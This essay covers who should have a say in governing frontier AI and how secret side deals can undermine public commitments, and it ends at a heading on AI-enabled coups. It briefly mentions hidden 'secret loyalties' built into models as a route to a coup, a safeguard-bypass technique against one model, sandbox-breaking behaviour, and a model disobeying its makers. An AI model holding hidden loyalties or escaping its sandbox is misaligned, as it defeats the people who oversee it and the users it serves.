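# Who should have a say in governing frontier AI, and whether developers can be bound by secret side deals

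## What is being decided, and what a secret side deal is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract and helping plan an experiment. A system is no longer considered frontier once others overtake it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "frontier" for models at or near the state of the art, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also goes by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Lawmakers want a more precise definition, because a company has to know in advance whether a law covers it. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶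 computing operations. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether that definition is still suitable.

A developer is a company or public body that trains frontier AI, and there are few of them in late 2026. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. All five, and the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models that Nolan places close behind the American frontier (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

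Investors pay for developers to train models, cloud companies run the computers, businesses and government agencies buy the products, and developers sometimes make agreements with each other. An outside party is anyone who makes an agreement with a developer, including another developer.

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces on its website that every customer will get its best model on the same day. A month later, it signs a confidential contract that promises one bank six months of sole access to its next model. The announcement stays on the website, and the other banks continue to plan around it.

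### The decisions

The first decision is whether to train a system at all, because training is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training with selected examples and rewards for good outputs. At both stages they also choose which abilities to build. Anthropic limited its newest model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI research, such as improving the design of language models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

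Training also shapes whose instructions the system follows. The developer, the business that builds a product on the model, the user and the state may all want different things from it, so someone has to decide whose wishes take priority. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists some of the harder cases in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) They include which side the system should take if a government and a company's leadership fall out, and whether it should ever disobey its makers and alert the public because they have become corrupt. Kokotajlo expects a tiny group of executives and officials to settle such questions. He offers this prediction tentatively, but nothing about the technology prevents it. The developers' contracts with the Pentagon raise the question of whose orders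 count in a military setting.

A developer could also answer the question dishonestly by building a secret loyalty into an AI system. This is a disposition to serve one person or group, hidden from the system's other users and overseers. The research organisation Forethought treats secret loyalties as one route to a coup.

Another decision is who gets access to which version of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, which it described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, released to everyone, had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations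 working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. That access is valuable. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that researchers had already published, the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. Both versions have the same list price, so admission to Mythos depends on verification, whereas the bank in the invented case buys priority access.

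The release date is another decision, because a company can use a model internally long before customers hear of it. Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Access and release are hard to separate in practice, because if one bank in the example has sole access for six months, the model is in effect released to every other bank six months later.

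Who may hold a model's weights is a more technical question with lasting effects. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download ("open-weight" release). Others keep the model closed and let customers send requests to it over the internet. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have copied. Theft would cause much the same loss of control, so the California law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

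The last thing to be decided is who gets the profits from a frontier model. They may go to shareholders, to a partner that supplied the computers, to staff, to a charity or, through tax or public ownership, to everyone. Private contracts, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, settle much of this. In the example, the developer has presumably sold the exclusive period, and its shareholders gain from a promise that its other customers still believe.

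### Four degrees of a say

People who ask for "a say" in these decisions can mean any of four degrees of influence: being informed, being heard, being able to block a decision, or being able to make it.

Being informed means learning what the developer has done or is about to do, without any power to change it. Under the California law, a developer must publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

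Being heard means giving your view to the people who decide, who may then ignore it. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, and report within 120 days.

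The power to block is stronger. The US government imposed export controls in June 2026 because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back by 1 July (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic had added a filter that stopped the technique "in over 99% of cases". The government did not design the filter or choose the terms of sale, but its power to withhold permission was enough to change the product.

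To decide is to make the choice oneself. For example, a presidential order of June 2026 provided for a category of "covered frontier models" and assigned the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to determine which models belong in it. The director, rather than the developer, decides this narrow question, though the review scheme attached to it is voluntary.

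Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This is not quite the same as any of the four. A customer who can veto a contract may never hear an explanation. A court that later punishes a developer for breaking a promise holds it to account, even though the court had no part in the original choice.

The four degrees also don't settle who should have them. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey the decision should. These principles lead to different answers in the equal-access case. The other banks and their depositors have a claim under the all-affected principle because they stand to lose from the exclusive contract, but they have none under a strict reading of the all-subjected principle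 because nobody has ordered them to do anything.

### Agreements, side deals and secret side deals

An agreement is an exchange of promises between two or more parties. It may be a signed contract, a memorandum or an understanding reached over dinner, and a court may or may not enforce it.

A side deal, which economists call a side contract, is an agreement that changes what a developer owes or will do under its public commitments, its charter or its legal duties. The definition needs a baseline of what the developer has already promised or owes. One baseline is the White House accord, whose signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company's founding documents may provide another, as may the California law, which requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish.

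Small changes to the invented case show what counts as a secret side deal. If the developer had given the bank only a discount, there would be no side deal, because it had promised equal access but nothing about price. If it had withdrawn the promise before signing, customers might be angry, but the contract would not change any commitment still in force. If it had signed and announced the exception the same day, it would have made a side deal, but not a secret one.

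A secret side deal is a side deal whose existence or terms are withheld from people who rely on the public commitments. That reliance distinguishes it from many confidential commercial contracts, since the people who cannot read those usually have no stake in what they contain. The other banks do have a stake, because some may have chosen this developer over a competitor because of the promise. The contract would still be secret in this sense even if the developer had shown it to a minister, its auditors and its whole board.

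A secret side deal is also distinct from a secret loyalty, which is a property of the model rather than an agreement between people or organisations. A developer can use a secret loyalty to carry out a side deal. If the developer had privately agreed to make the model favour the bank's products in its answers to everyone, the contract would be the side deal and the model's hidden bias would be the loyalty, and an investigator might find either one without the other.

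### How secret a deal can be

A side deal is most secret when nobody outside the parties knows it exists. The other banks believe the equal-access promise and have no reason to ask questions. They would learn of the deal only through a leak, a lawsuit or a lucky guess.

Outsiders may instead know that the agreement exists but be unable to read it. Suppose the developer and the bank announce a "partnership" without publishing its terms. The other banks can complain and press for details, but they cannot tell whether the partnership means six months of sole access or a joint training course.

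One real case of a withheld text is the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models that US officials spent two months working on in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted it at a White House meeting in August. The administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not published the text on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The known details come from sources who spoke to reporters. Nolan reports that developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that the "trusted partners" on a list that is not public will get early access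 to the most powerful systems.

It is unclear whether the framework is also a side deal. It would be one if it changed what a developer owes under its public commitments, for instance by requiring a company that had promised equal access to serve the trusted partners first. Outsiders cannot check this without the text. There is a plausible reason to keep some of the framework secret, since publishing a detailed test for dangerous abilities might help someone build a model that evades it. This is a much stronger reason for withholding the test questions than for withholding the list of partners.

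In the mildest form, the parties publish the text with parts blacked out. The other banks can see that a clause grants access to a named customer, but not for how long. How much they learn depends on what is redacted, and rules can help here. The California law lets developers redact trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the safety documents it requires them to publish. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These rules do not cover a contract with a bank.

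Graded disclosure is a deliberate form of secrecy in which a regulator, legislature or auditor sees an agreement in full, while the public sees a summary, a redacted text or a delayed release. California already handles reports of serious safety incidents similarly. Developers send them to a state office, the reports are exempt from the public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. In the invented case, a regulator would read the whole contract, and customers would learn that somebody had exclusive access for a limited time.

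### Why the two questions belong together

People cannot exercise a say over terms they cannot see. Suppose the other banks had every degree of influence over the developer's access policy. The developer would inform them, but only of the promise it had since replaced. When it consulted them, they would comment on a policy it no longer followed. They could veto exclusive contracts, but would not know that one existed. Even if they voted for equal access, the bank with the secret deal would still begin its six months of exclusive access.

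Smaller AI companies were in a milder version of that position in 2026. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the White House framework, and a coalition from both left and right asked for its publication, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Some of the smaller firms told Nolan they feared that customers would drift towards "government-approved" closed models, but they could not point to the clause that would cause the drift or propose a better one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

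Whether a secret side deal is discovered also depends on what powers the oversight body has. A body with the right to inspect a developer's contracts could find the bank's six months during routine work, without a leak or a lawsuit, but a body that may only comment on what the developer chooses to publish could not.

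## Who has a claim to take part

Suppose an American developer has trained a model that can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. Whoever learns of such a flaw first can either repair it or use it to break in. A hospital in Kenya and a bank in Brazil run much the same software as a firm in Ohio, so releasing the model would help or endanger people in almost every country. The developer could sell the model to everyone, offer it only to defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5, or keep it for itself.

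People can claim a part in that decision on several grounds. The release may affect them, or they may have to obey whoever makes the decision. They may own the developer or have paid for the model, know more than others about software security, or hold a mandate from voters. Philosophers have argued most about the first two grounds.

### Being affected

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the all-affected principle to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are at the mercy of forces they hardly control. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, some supporters would give all affected people an equal chance to take part, while others would give people influence in proportion to their stakes.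 Proportional influence suits democracy better if the point of voting is to add up interests. It would give the Kenyan hospital more weight than someone with one old laptop, but somebody would have to measure their stakes.

The principle as usually stated is also circular. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the hospital is unaffected. If it sells the model to everyone, criminals may use it to shut the hospital down. So nobody can tell whether the decision affects the hospital until it has been made, and the decision may depend on whether the hospital took part. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the solution he first gave in 2007, which is to include everyone who would probably be affected by at least one possible decision on at least one possible agenda. The agenda matters because a developer could otherwise shrink the electorate by limiting the options, for example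 to releasing the model on Tuesday or on Thursday, a choice that affects hardly anyone.

Goodin accepts the implication that ideally everyone in the world would have a vote on everything. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little empathy with strangers. But he sees no harm in including people with nothing at stake. If people vote purely on their interests, he argues, those without an interest will vote at random and not affect the result.

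That is true only on average. If four billion indifferent people each tossed a coin, one side would typically win by tens of thousands of votes, enough to outvote a town whose residents stood to lose everything. Goodin himself notes a bigger worry, that unaffected people may not vote at random. Someone with no vulnerable software might well vote on the flaw-finding model according to her feelings about America.

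Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds Goodin's version as implausible as the one it replaced. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This excludes people who could be affected only by a far-fetched or unlawful decision. It still includes the Kenyan hospital, because the US government can control exports of such models, as it did in June 2026, and anyone can foresee what criminals would do with this one.

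Future people are harder to include. They cannot vote, but Goodin points out that the principle concerns interests, and a guardian can represent someone else's interests, as parents do for their children. He doubts that this works over centuries. With two children per person and a new generation every 30 years, someone alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin's figure of 256 seems to be a slip), and each of them would have 1,024 ancestors in our generation. Nobody can feel much personal responsibility for so many descendants shared with so many other ancestors. Goodin would therefore write duties to future people into law and appoint a commissioner to complain when the state breaks them. He thinks a democracy that fails to protect future people is to that extent undemocratic, no matter how large a majority supports that failure.

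The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who wrote *Future People*, disagrees. He argues that present decisions cannot affect people in the distant future, so the principle need not include them. One reason to think so, from Derek Parfit's work, is that large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born. Someone who would not otherwise have existed can hardly complain that the decision left her worse off. The dispute matters little for an ordinary sale of the flaw-finding model, since today's software will be gone in a century. It matters more if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can take them back.

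### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick denied, in the section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) headed "Having a say over what affects you", that being affected by a choice gives anyone a right to share in it. His best-known example is marriage. A woman's choice of husband may change the lives of the suitors she rejects, but they have no right to take part in it. The chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024) adds the example of candidates for a university post. The appointment affects them more than anyone, but it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. A developer could likewise argue that people affected by its model have no right, on that ground alone, to share in decisions about it.

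The usual reply is that the principle applies only within the limits set by people's rights. It does not apply to the woman's choice of husband or a university's choice of staff, because each has a right to make that choice. Goodin can give a similar reply, because he extends the vote to everyone but limits what they may vote on. He argues that the reasons for counting votes are also reasons to protect life, liberty and property from a majority.

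Whether this reply helps the developer depends on what the developer has a right to do. A hospital that is attacked loses control of its own computers, whereas the suitors never had a claim to the marriage. The developer can answer that criminals would do the damage, but that answer is weak if the developer can foresee the attacks and could prevent many of them by vetting its customers. Nozick's examples show that being affected by a decision isn't enough to give someone a say in it, but they don't show that the owner of a dangerous product may decide alone.

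*Who Should Decide?* takes the objection further. Even if the candidates are excluded from the decision, a university could let the whole department choose, or a committee, or a committee with outside experts. Only the first option fits the all-affected principle easily, but the others can be just as good. The chapter concludes that affected interests usually bear on how people should decide, rather than on who should decide. Decision-makers should take those interests into account, though there are exceptions, such as that a hiring committee shouldn't choose a candidate based on who most needs the job.

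For the flaw-finding model, that would mean the developer must consider the Kenyan hospital but need not ask it anything. This seems too little, because someone who relies on others to weigh her interests needs them to know what those interests are and to have no strong reason to discount them. The developer doesn't know how long the hospital takes to install a repair, and profits from a quick release. That is a good argument for at least hearing the hospital.

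### Having to obey

Under the all-subjected principle, a claim to take part requires more than a stake in the outcome. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, develops a version of the principle for national borders. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that personal autonomy requires adequate mental capacities, a decent range of options and independence from another person's will. Coercion may leave the first two intact, but it always takes away independence, which is why slaves lack autonomy even under a master who gives them plenty of options.

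Coercion therefore needs a justification that respects autonomy. According to Abizadeh, liberals require the justification to consider everyone's interests and equal status. Democrats also require that the people being coerced have a real opportunity to take part in the decisions. Since border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, a democrat must accept that foreigners are owed a part in deciding border policy. Abizadeh stresses that his argument doesn't depend on the all-affected principle.

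Critics have challenged each step. James, in *Legitimidade Democrática e Fronteiras Coercivamente Impostas*, contests the commitment to autonomy, the premise that coercion requires democratic approval, and the factual claim that border laws coerce all foreigners. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* narrows the principle's reach for domestic laws. *Who Should Decide?* offers everyday counterexamples: I may call the police to keep a stranger out of my flat without consulting him, and a teacher may set an exam without asking her pupils to vote on it.

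A defender can reply that the flat is an easy case because everyone agrees whose it is. Where people reasonably disagree about their rights, those who will face coercion should help settle the matter. *Who Should Decide?* argues that participation doesn't obviously preserve anyone's autonomy, because an outvoted minority still has to obey a law it thinks mistaken. A vote may express equal status and give people a sense of ownership, but those are values to weigh against others, such as stability.

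The principle gives odd results for the flaw-finding model, because some of the people with the most to lose have no claim to take part. The developer gives orders to its staff and sets terms for its customers, but it commands nobody at the Kenyan hospital. If criminals use the model to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom, the criminals, not the developer, coerce the hospital.

If the US government forbade the model's export, a Kenyan security firm that wanted to buy it would face a barrier backed by force, somewhat like a migrant at a border. On Abizadeh's reasoning, the firm could demand a part in the decision. It would have no such claim if the developer simply refused to sell, although it would be just as unable to defend its clients. State force calls for special justification, but a principle based only on force leaves out much of what a private developer can do to people.

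### A vote cannot settle who may vote

The developer might try to avoid these problems by holding a referendum. Suppose 60% of Americans favour release and 70% of everyone else opposes it. The result then depends on who may vote, and people will fight over that. Another vote can't settle the dispute, because people would first have to agree on who may vote in it, and any vote on that would raise the same question. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem.

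Goodin argues that we can't take existing communities as given, for example by letting Americans decide because they are a people with their own institutions. That would leave a democrat with no grounds to object to any exclusion. A community where one person in a thousand votes would be as democratic as one where every adult does, and campaigners for women's suffrage would have been wrong to appeal to democracy. Abizadeh adds that drawing a boundary is itself an exercise of power over the people left outside. In *On the Demos and Its Kin*, he argues that culture can't justify existing boundaries either, because there is no way to fix a nation's cultural boundaries before politics begins.

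Goodin and Abizadeh both conclude that democracy has no natural outer limit. This needn't mean a world referendum on every question. Abizadeh discusses subsidiarity, the principle that authority over a matter should go to the smallest political unit that can control it effectively. A town could decide whether its schools use an AI tutor, but no town or country can control what a worldwide release of the flaw-finding model does. Subsidiarity therefore favours an international body for the release, though no suitable global institution exists, as Abizadeh admits for borders.

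*Who Should Decide?* abandons the search for a single rule. It treats democracy as a family of institutions, including free elections and universal suffrage, that people adopt because, in the right circumstances, these institutions serve equality, peace, basic rights and other values. The useful question is then which division of power serves those values in a given case. This approach avoids the regress, but it gives less guidance when people disagree about the values, as they do about AI.

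The problem also arises in technical work. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the mathematics of voting to study how the public could control AI development at each stage, from permission to build a system to its behaviour in use. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder, but accept that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages. They say a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set the weights. But somebody must choose the council, so any real procedure has to begin with a group that no vote has approved. A sensible test of that group is whether people it left out can join later.

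### Owning, knowing and having a mandate

Ownership is a simple and appealing basis for a claim to decide. In an example from *Who Should Decide?*, Marc chooses which charity gets his money because the money is his, and a forced gift would defeat the purpose of giving. Shareholders who financed a model can make a similar argument. It covers many decisions, such as the product's price and name, but not uses of their property that put other people's property at risk.

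It is also unclear who has contributed. Taxpayers have a claim of this kind if public money supported the work. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI* that AI systems draw their value partly from training data that people produced over centuries. Bachmann and colleagues report that some researchers call those people "co-designers", who usually get neither pay nor influence. If contributing to a project gives someone a claim, millions of writers and programmers have a small one. Another option is to spread share ownership more widely, as in Nick Bostrom's proposal for open investment in AI companies.

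Knowledge supports a claim because it tends to improve decisions. According to *Who Should Decide?*, a lecturer sets the exam for her own course because this generally produces the fairest and best-designed exams. Security researchers can likewise help by estimating how many flaws the model would find and how quickly companies could repair them, but these estimates don't determine how much risk a Kenyan patient should bear to make American software safer. The people who know the model best also tend to work for the developer and may gain from its release.

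People outside research also have useful knowledge. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) draws on projects that Scandinavian researchers and trade unions began in the 1970s, when computers threatened to replace or deskill workers. The researchers treated workers as experts on their own jobs, with a democratic right to shape the tools that were changing those jobs. A hospital technician who knows which machines can't be switched off for repairs has a claim to be heard on the same basis. Training a large general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues don't think community participation can overcome that barrier, so they concentrate on systems that people build on top of such models.

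Elected officials act for a whole population, which can remove them. Their procedures already exist, so they can make urgent decisions without first solving the boundary problem. But an American official has no mandate from Kenyans, and may have only a weak one from Americans, who probably voted on taxes or immigration without considering software flaws.

*Who Should Decide?* draws on its author's experience as an Italian living in Britain in 2016, without a vote in either the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. The American result seemed to matter more, but being excluded from the British vote felt more unfair. The chapter offers two explanations. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the American president is impractical. EU citizens had also moved to Britain on the understanding that they would keep certain rights,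 and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving them a say.

That second explanation suggests another ground, reliance, which would also cover the other banks in the equal-access example. One difficulty raised in the chapter is that any EU country could always leave, so perhaps nobody broke the terms. A developer may similarly have reserved the right to change its policy. But that right would excuse only a change made openly, so reliance supports at least a claim to be informed.

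### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often promise to democratise AI without handing any decision to the public. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things they may mean. Democratising *use* makes AI systems cheap and easy for many people to use. Democratising *development* helps more people build and modify them, as when over 1,000 volunteers developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* distributes the money AI earns more widely, for instance through taxes or a "windfall clause", a company's binding commitment to donate part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* brings democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop and share AI.

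These aims can conflict. Publishing the flaw-finding model's weights would democratise its use and development more than any other option, but if most people preferred to restrict the model, the developer would be overriding them. Seger and colleagues give a similar case, an AI tool for discovering drugs that someone could also use to design poisons. Few people need the tool itself, and many can benefit from the medicines, so a small group could run it on everyone's behalf. They conclude that wider access is good only when it serves the people it affects, and that democratic governance is the main way to settle the trade-offs.

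They also warn that a partly restricted release may not stay restricted. When Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone leaked them within about a week. Before the public chooses "vetted defenders only" for the flaw-finding model, it should know that this restriction may only briefly delay wider access.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes wider public participation in AI governance. He thinks the call for it is weakly grounded because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, and redundant because it overlaps with existing structures of government. He also argues that participation takes resources, which leads to new injustices, and that the public can overlook moral problems. He doesn't think participation is the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would prefer to make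 the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

His point about legitimacy is persuasive if only those who rule others need legitimacy, but less so if a developer can expose a hospital to attack without ruling anyone. The charge of redundancy applies to decisions that a legislature or agency already controls, but not to a release that no law governs. Existing governments also give foreigners no vote, and voters can't judge officials on rules they aren't allowed to read, such as the White House's unpublished review framework.

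The burden of participation is a serious objection to involving everyone in every design choice. It is a weaker objection to a citizens' assembly, which needs only a sample of the public, or to the intermediaries that Bachmann and colleagues suggest, such as regulators and civil society groups. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out a Democracy Levels Framework, which Bachmann and colleagues describe as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A scale like that allows more participation in a few major decisions than in the rest. Himmelreich's remedy is compatible with this, so the disagreement is largely about which decisions warrant more participation.

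### Whether to build it at all

The developer decides to train its model before it asks who may use it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) address that earlier decision, asking whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. They define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human.

Lazar and Pascal's first answer is no, at least under present arrangements. AGI could change economies and politics more than any earlier invention, and a few people at very few companies are choosing to build it. Most public debate is about rules to limit the harm. Lazar and Pascal want to settle first whether to build AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology. They don't think a company board, even a public-spirited one, can make this decision for everyone, because it can't adequately represent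 the societies that AGI would transform.

Lazar and Pascal are also wary of companies that invite public input, because the company still controls the agenda and chooses where input is welcome. Investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will also want a return. If the public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want governments to fund a capable public counterpart to private research, alongside deep democratic oversight.

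In their view, even a safe AGI could be bad for democracy. If it governed better than people do, people would be strongly tempted to let it carry out policies, then choose them, and finally set society's priorities. Citizens would gradually hand over control, without any machine having to rebel, because each step looked sensible at the time.

The argument relies on the all-affected principle, so it has some of the same problems. If Americans voted for AGI, they would commit Kenyans too, and if they voted against it, another country might build it instead. Cloning is an imperfect precedent, since far less money depended on it. Still, Nozick's examples are weakest here. Nobody has an obvious private right to reorganise every society on Earth, and a government that leaves the decision to companies has also made a choice.

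### Where the grounds agree and where they part

Applied to the release of the flaw-finding model, the grounds give these results:

| Ground | Staff | Shareholders | Citizens of the developer's country | Foreigners | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through guardians or legal duties, for Goodin; distant generations have no claim, for Tännsjö |
| Having to obey the developer | Yes | No | No | No, unless they work for it | No |
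| Having to obey a government order on release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Abizadeh's reasoning, if it bars them by force | Only if the order lasts |
| Owning or funding | If they hold shares | Yes | If taxes helped to pay | If they hold shares | No |
| Knowing the subject | Many of them | Not as shareholders | Security experts and technicians | Security experts and technicians | No |
| Having a mandate from voters | No | No | Through elected officials | No | No |

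All of these grounds depend on people knowing what the developer plans and has promised, so even someone who accepts only the owners' claim has a reason to object when managers hide a side deal from shareholders. The grounds also allow most people to leave most decisions to others, except for Goodin's worldwide franchise, which he offers as an ideal.

These grounds for a say differ most in how they treat foreigners. On the all-affected principle, the Kenyan hospital has as good a claim as one in Ohio, and a better one if its software is older. It has no claim based on an American electoral mandate, or on the all-subjected principle when a private company makes the decision. Future people have an even weaker claim, since only the all-affected principle might give them much of one, and its supporters disagree about whether it does. The grounds also support different degrees of say. Owners and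 elected officials usually claim the power to decide, while expertise and reliance more easily support a right to be heard or informed. The hospital's claim is strong enough for a hearing, and since it would bear much of the damage from a mistake, there is a reasonable case for letting a body that represents it block decisions.

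## Arguments for and against leaving control with a few

A hospital with a good claim to be heard might still be safer if a small, competent team controlled the flaw-finding model. Supporters of that arrangement can argue that someone will hold the team to account if it behaves badly. Whether that is reassuring depends on what accountability involves and whether anyone could still enforce it against people who control very capable AI.

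### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, counts ministers, courts, audit offices and journalists among those who can hold an actor to account. They must be able to question and judge the actor, and the actor must face possible consequences, because without that possibility it is only supplying information.

Many forms of openness fail this test. If the developer publishes a report on the flaw-finding model, the Kenyan hospital can read it but can't make anyone explain why the release came before the repairs. If the developer consults the hospital beforehand, the hospital has taken part, but nobody owes it an explanation afterwards. A regulator who could question the head of security and then fine the company would hold the developer to account. A weaker body might too. Ombudsmen often can't punish anyone, but Bovens points out that they can expose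 a failure to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister.

One advantage of concentrated control is that outsiders can more easily tell who is responsible for a decision. This is hard when many people are involved, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If one team chose the training data, another tested the model and twelve partners approved its release, each could blame the others. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, observe that giving a power to a particular officeholder makes it clear whom to blame. But this helps only if somebody can remove that person. A record of who approved what would also solve much of the problem of many hands without reducing the number of people involved.

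Grant and Keohane mainly ask who is entitled to judge an actor who holds power. Their delegation model gives that right to the people who entrusted the actor with power, and their participation model gives it to the people whom the actor's decisions affect. Both models allow for different amounts of discretion. Someone delegated power may be an agent who carries out instructions, or a trustee who uses her own judgement within the duties of an office. A judge, for example, is a trustee, and should defy whoever appointed her if they want her to bend the law.

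The delegation and participation models can conflict within one institution. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its board, so under the delegation model it answers to them, and above all to the United States. But the Bank also says that public institutions should answer to poor people, which reflects the participation model. Similarly, a developer's managers may faithfully serve the shareholders who entrusted them with money while ignoring the hospital.

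Delegation alone is a poor standard for a frontier AI developer. Grant and Keohane note that multinational firms acquired their international power without authorisation from anyone who represents the world's people. Participation alone is hard to organise, since on a simple reading everyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Grant and Keohane therefore identify seven more modest mechanisms, including courts, funders, markets, peers and reputation. In the late 1990s, for example, activists criticised Nike for using sweatshop contractors, although it had not necessarily broken any law. Hospitals could put similar pressure on the developer by boycotting it, but that would work only while the developer needed customers.

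### Setting powers against each other

Accountability comes after the act, but it can still prevent abuse because people who expect punishment behave better. This deterrent fails when the act removes whoever would impose the punishment, as when a leader dissolves the parliament that would have investigated them.

Checks and balances apply earlier than accountability does, while a decision is still being made. Grant and Keohane define them as arrangements in which a decision needs the cooperation of actors with different institutional interests. The American president's veto is a check, for instance, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Bovens traces the idea to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, among them James Madison. On this view, voters and elected leaders are not enough, so a constitution should also create institutions, such as independent courts, that can resist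 a leader who overreaches.

For the flaw-finding model, a law might require the developer, the defence ministry and the health regulator to agree before a general release. The developer wants revenue, the ministry may want to keep some flaws secret for its spies to use, and the regulator wants hospitals to repair their systems first. Each therefore has a reason to expose misconduct by the others. The arrangement fails if their interests converge, which a side deal can bring about. If the ministry secretly promised the developer a large contract in return for keeping certain flaws quiet, the law would still require three approvals, but the ministry's would no longer be a check on the developer.

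### Rulers need people who can refuse

Formal checks also need people to carry them out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it.

To see how far this protects a country, imagine a general who sends three battalions to seize parliament and the television station. In one version, other commanders hear about it early and move their troops to defend parliament. Officials ignore the general's decrees, power workers strike, and the coup collapses even though his own soldiers obeyed him. In the other, the same battalions block the roads and broadcast that the whole army has joined them. The other commanders dislike the general just as much, but they think resistance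 is hopeless and stay in their barracks, and officials go to work the next morning.

Whether a coup succeeds depends partly on what people expect others to do. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and they often succeed by appearing inevitable. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the need for people's cooperation doesn't reliably prevent them. But that count leaves out the coups that nobody attempted for fear that people would refuse to cooperate. Forethought thinks mature democracies seldom have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

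### Three ways AI could remove that protection

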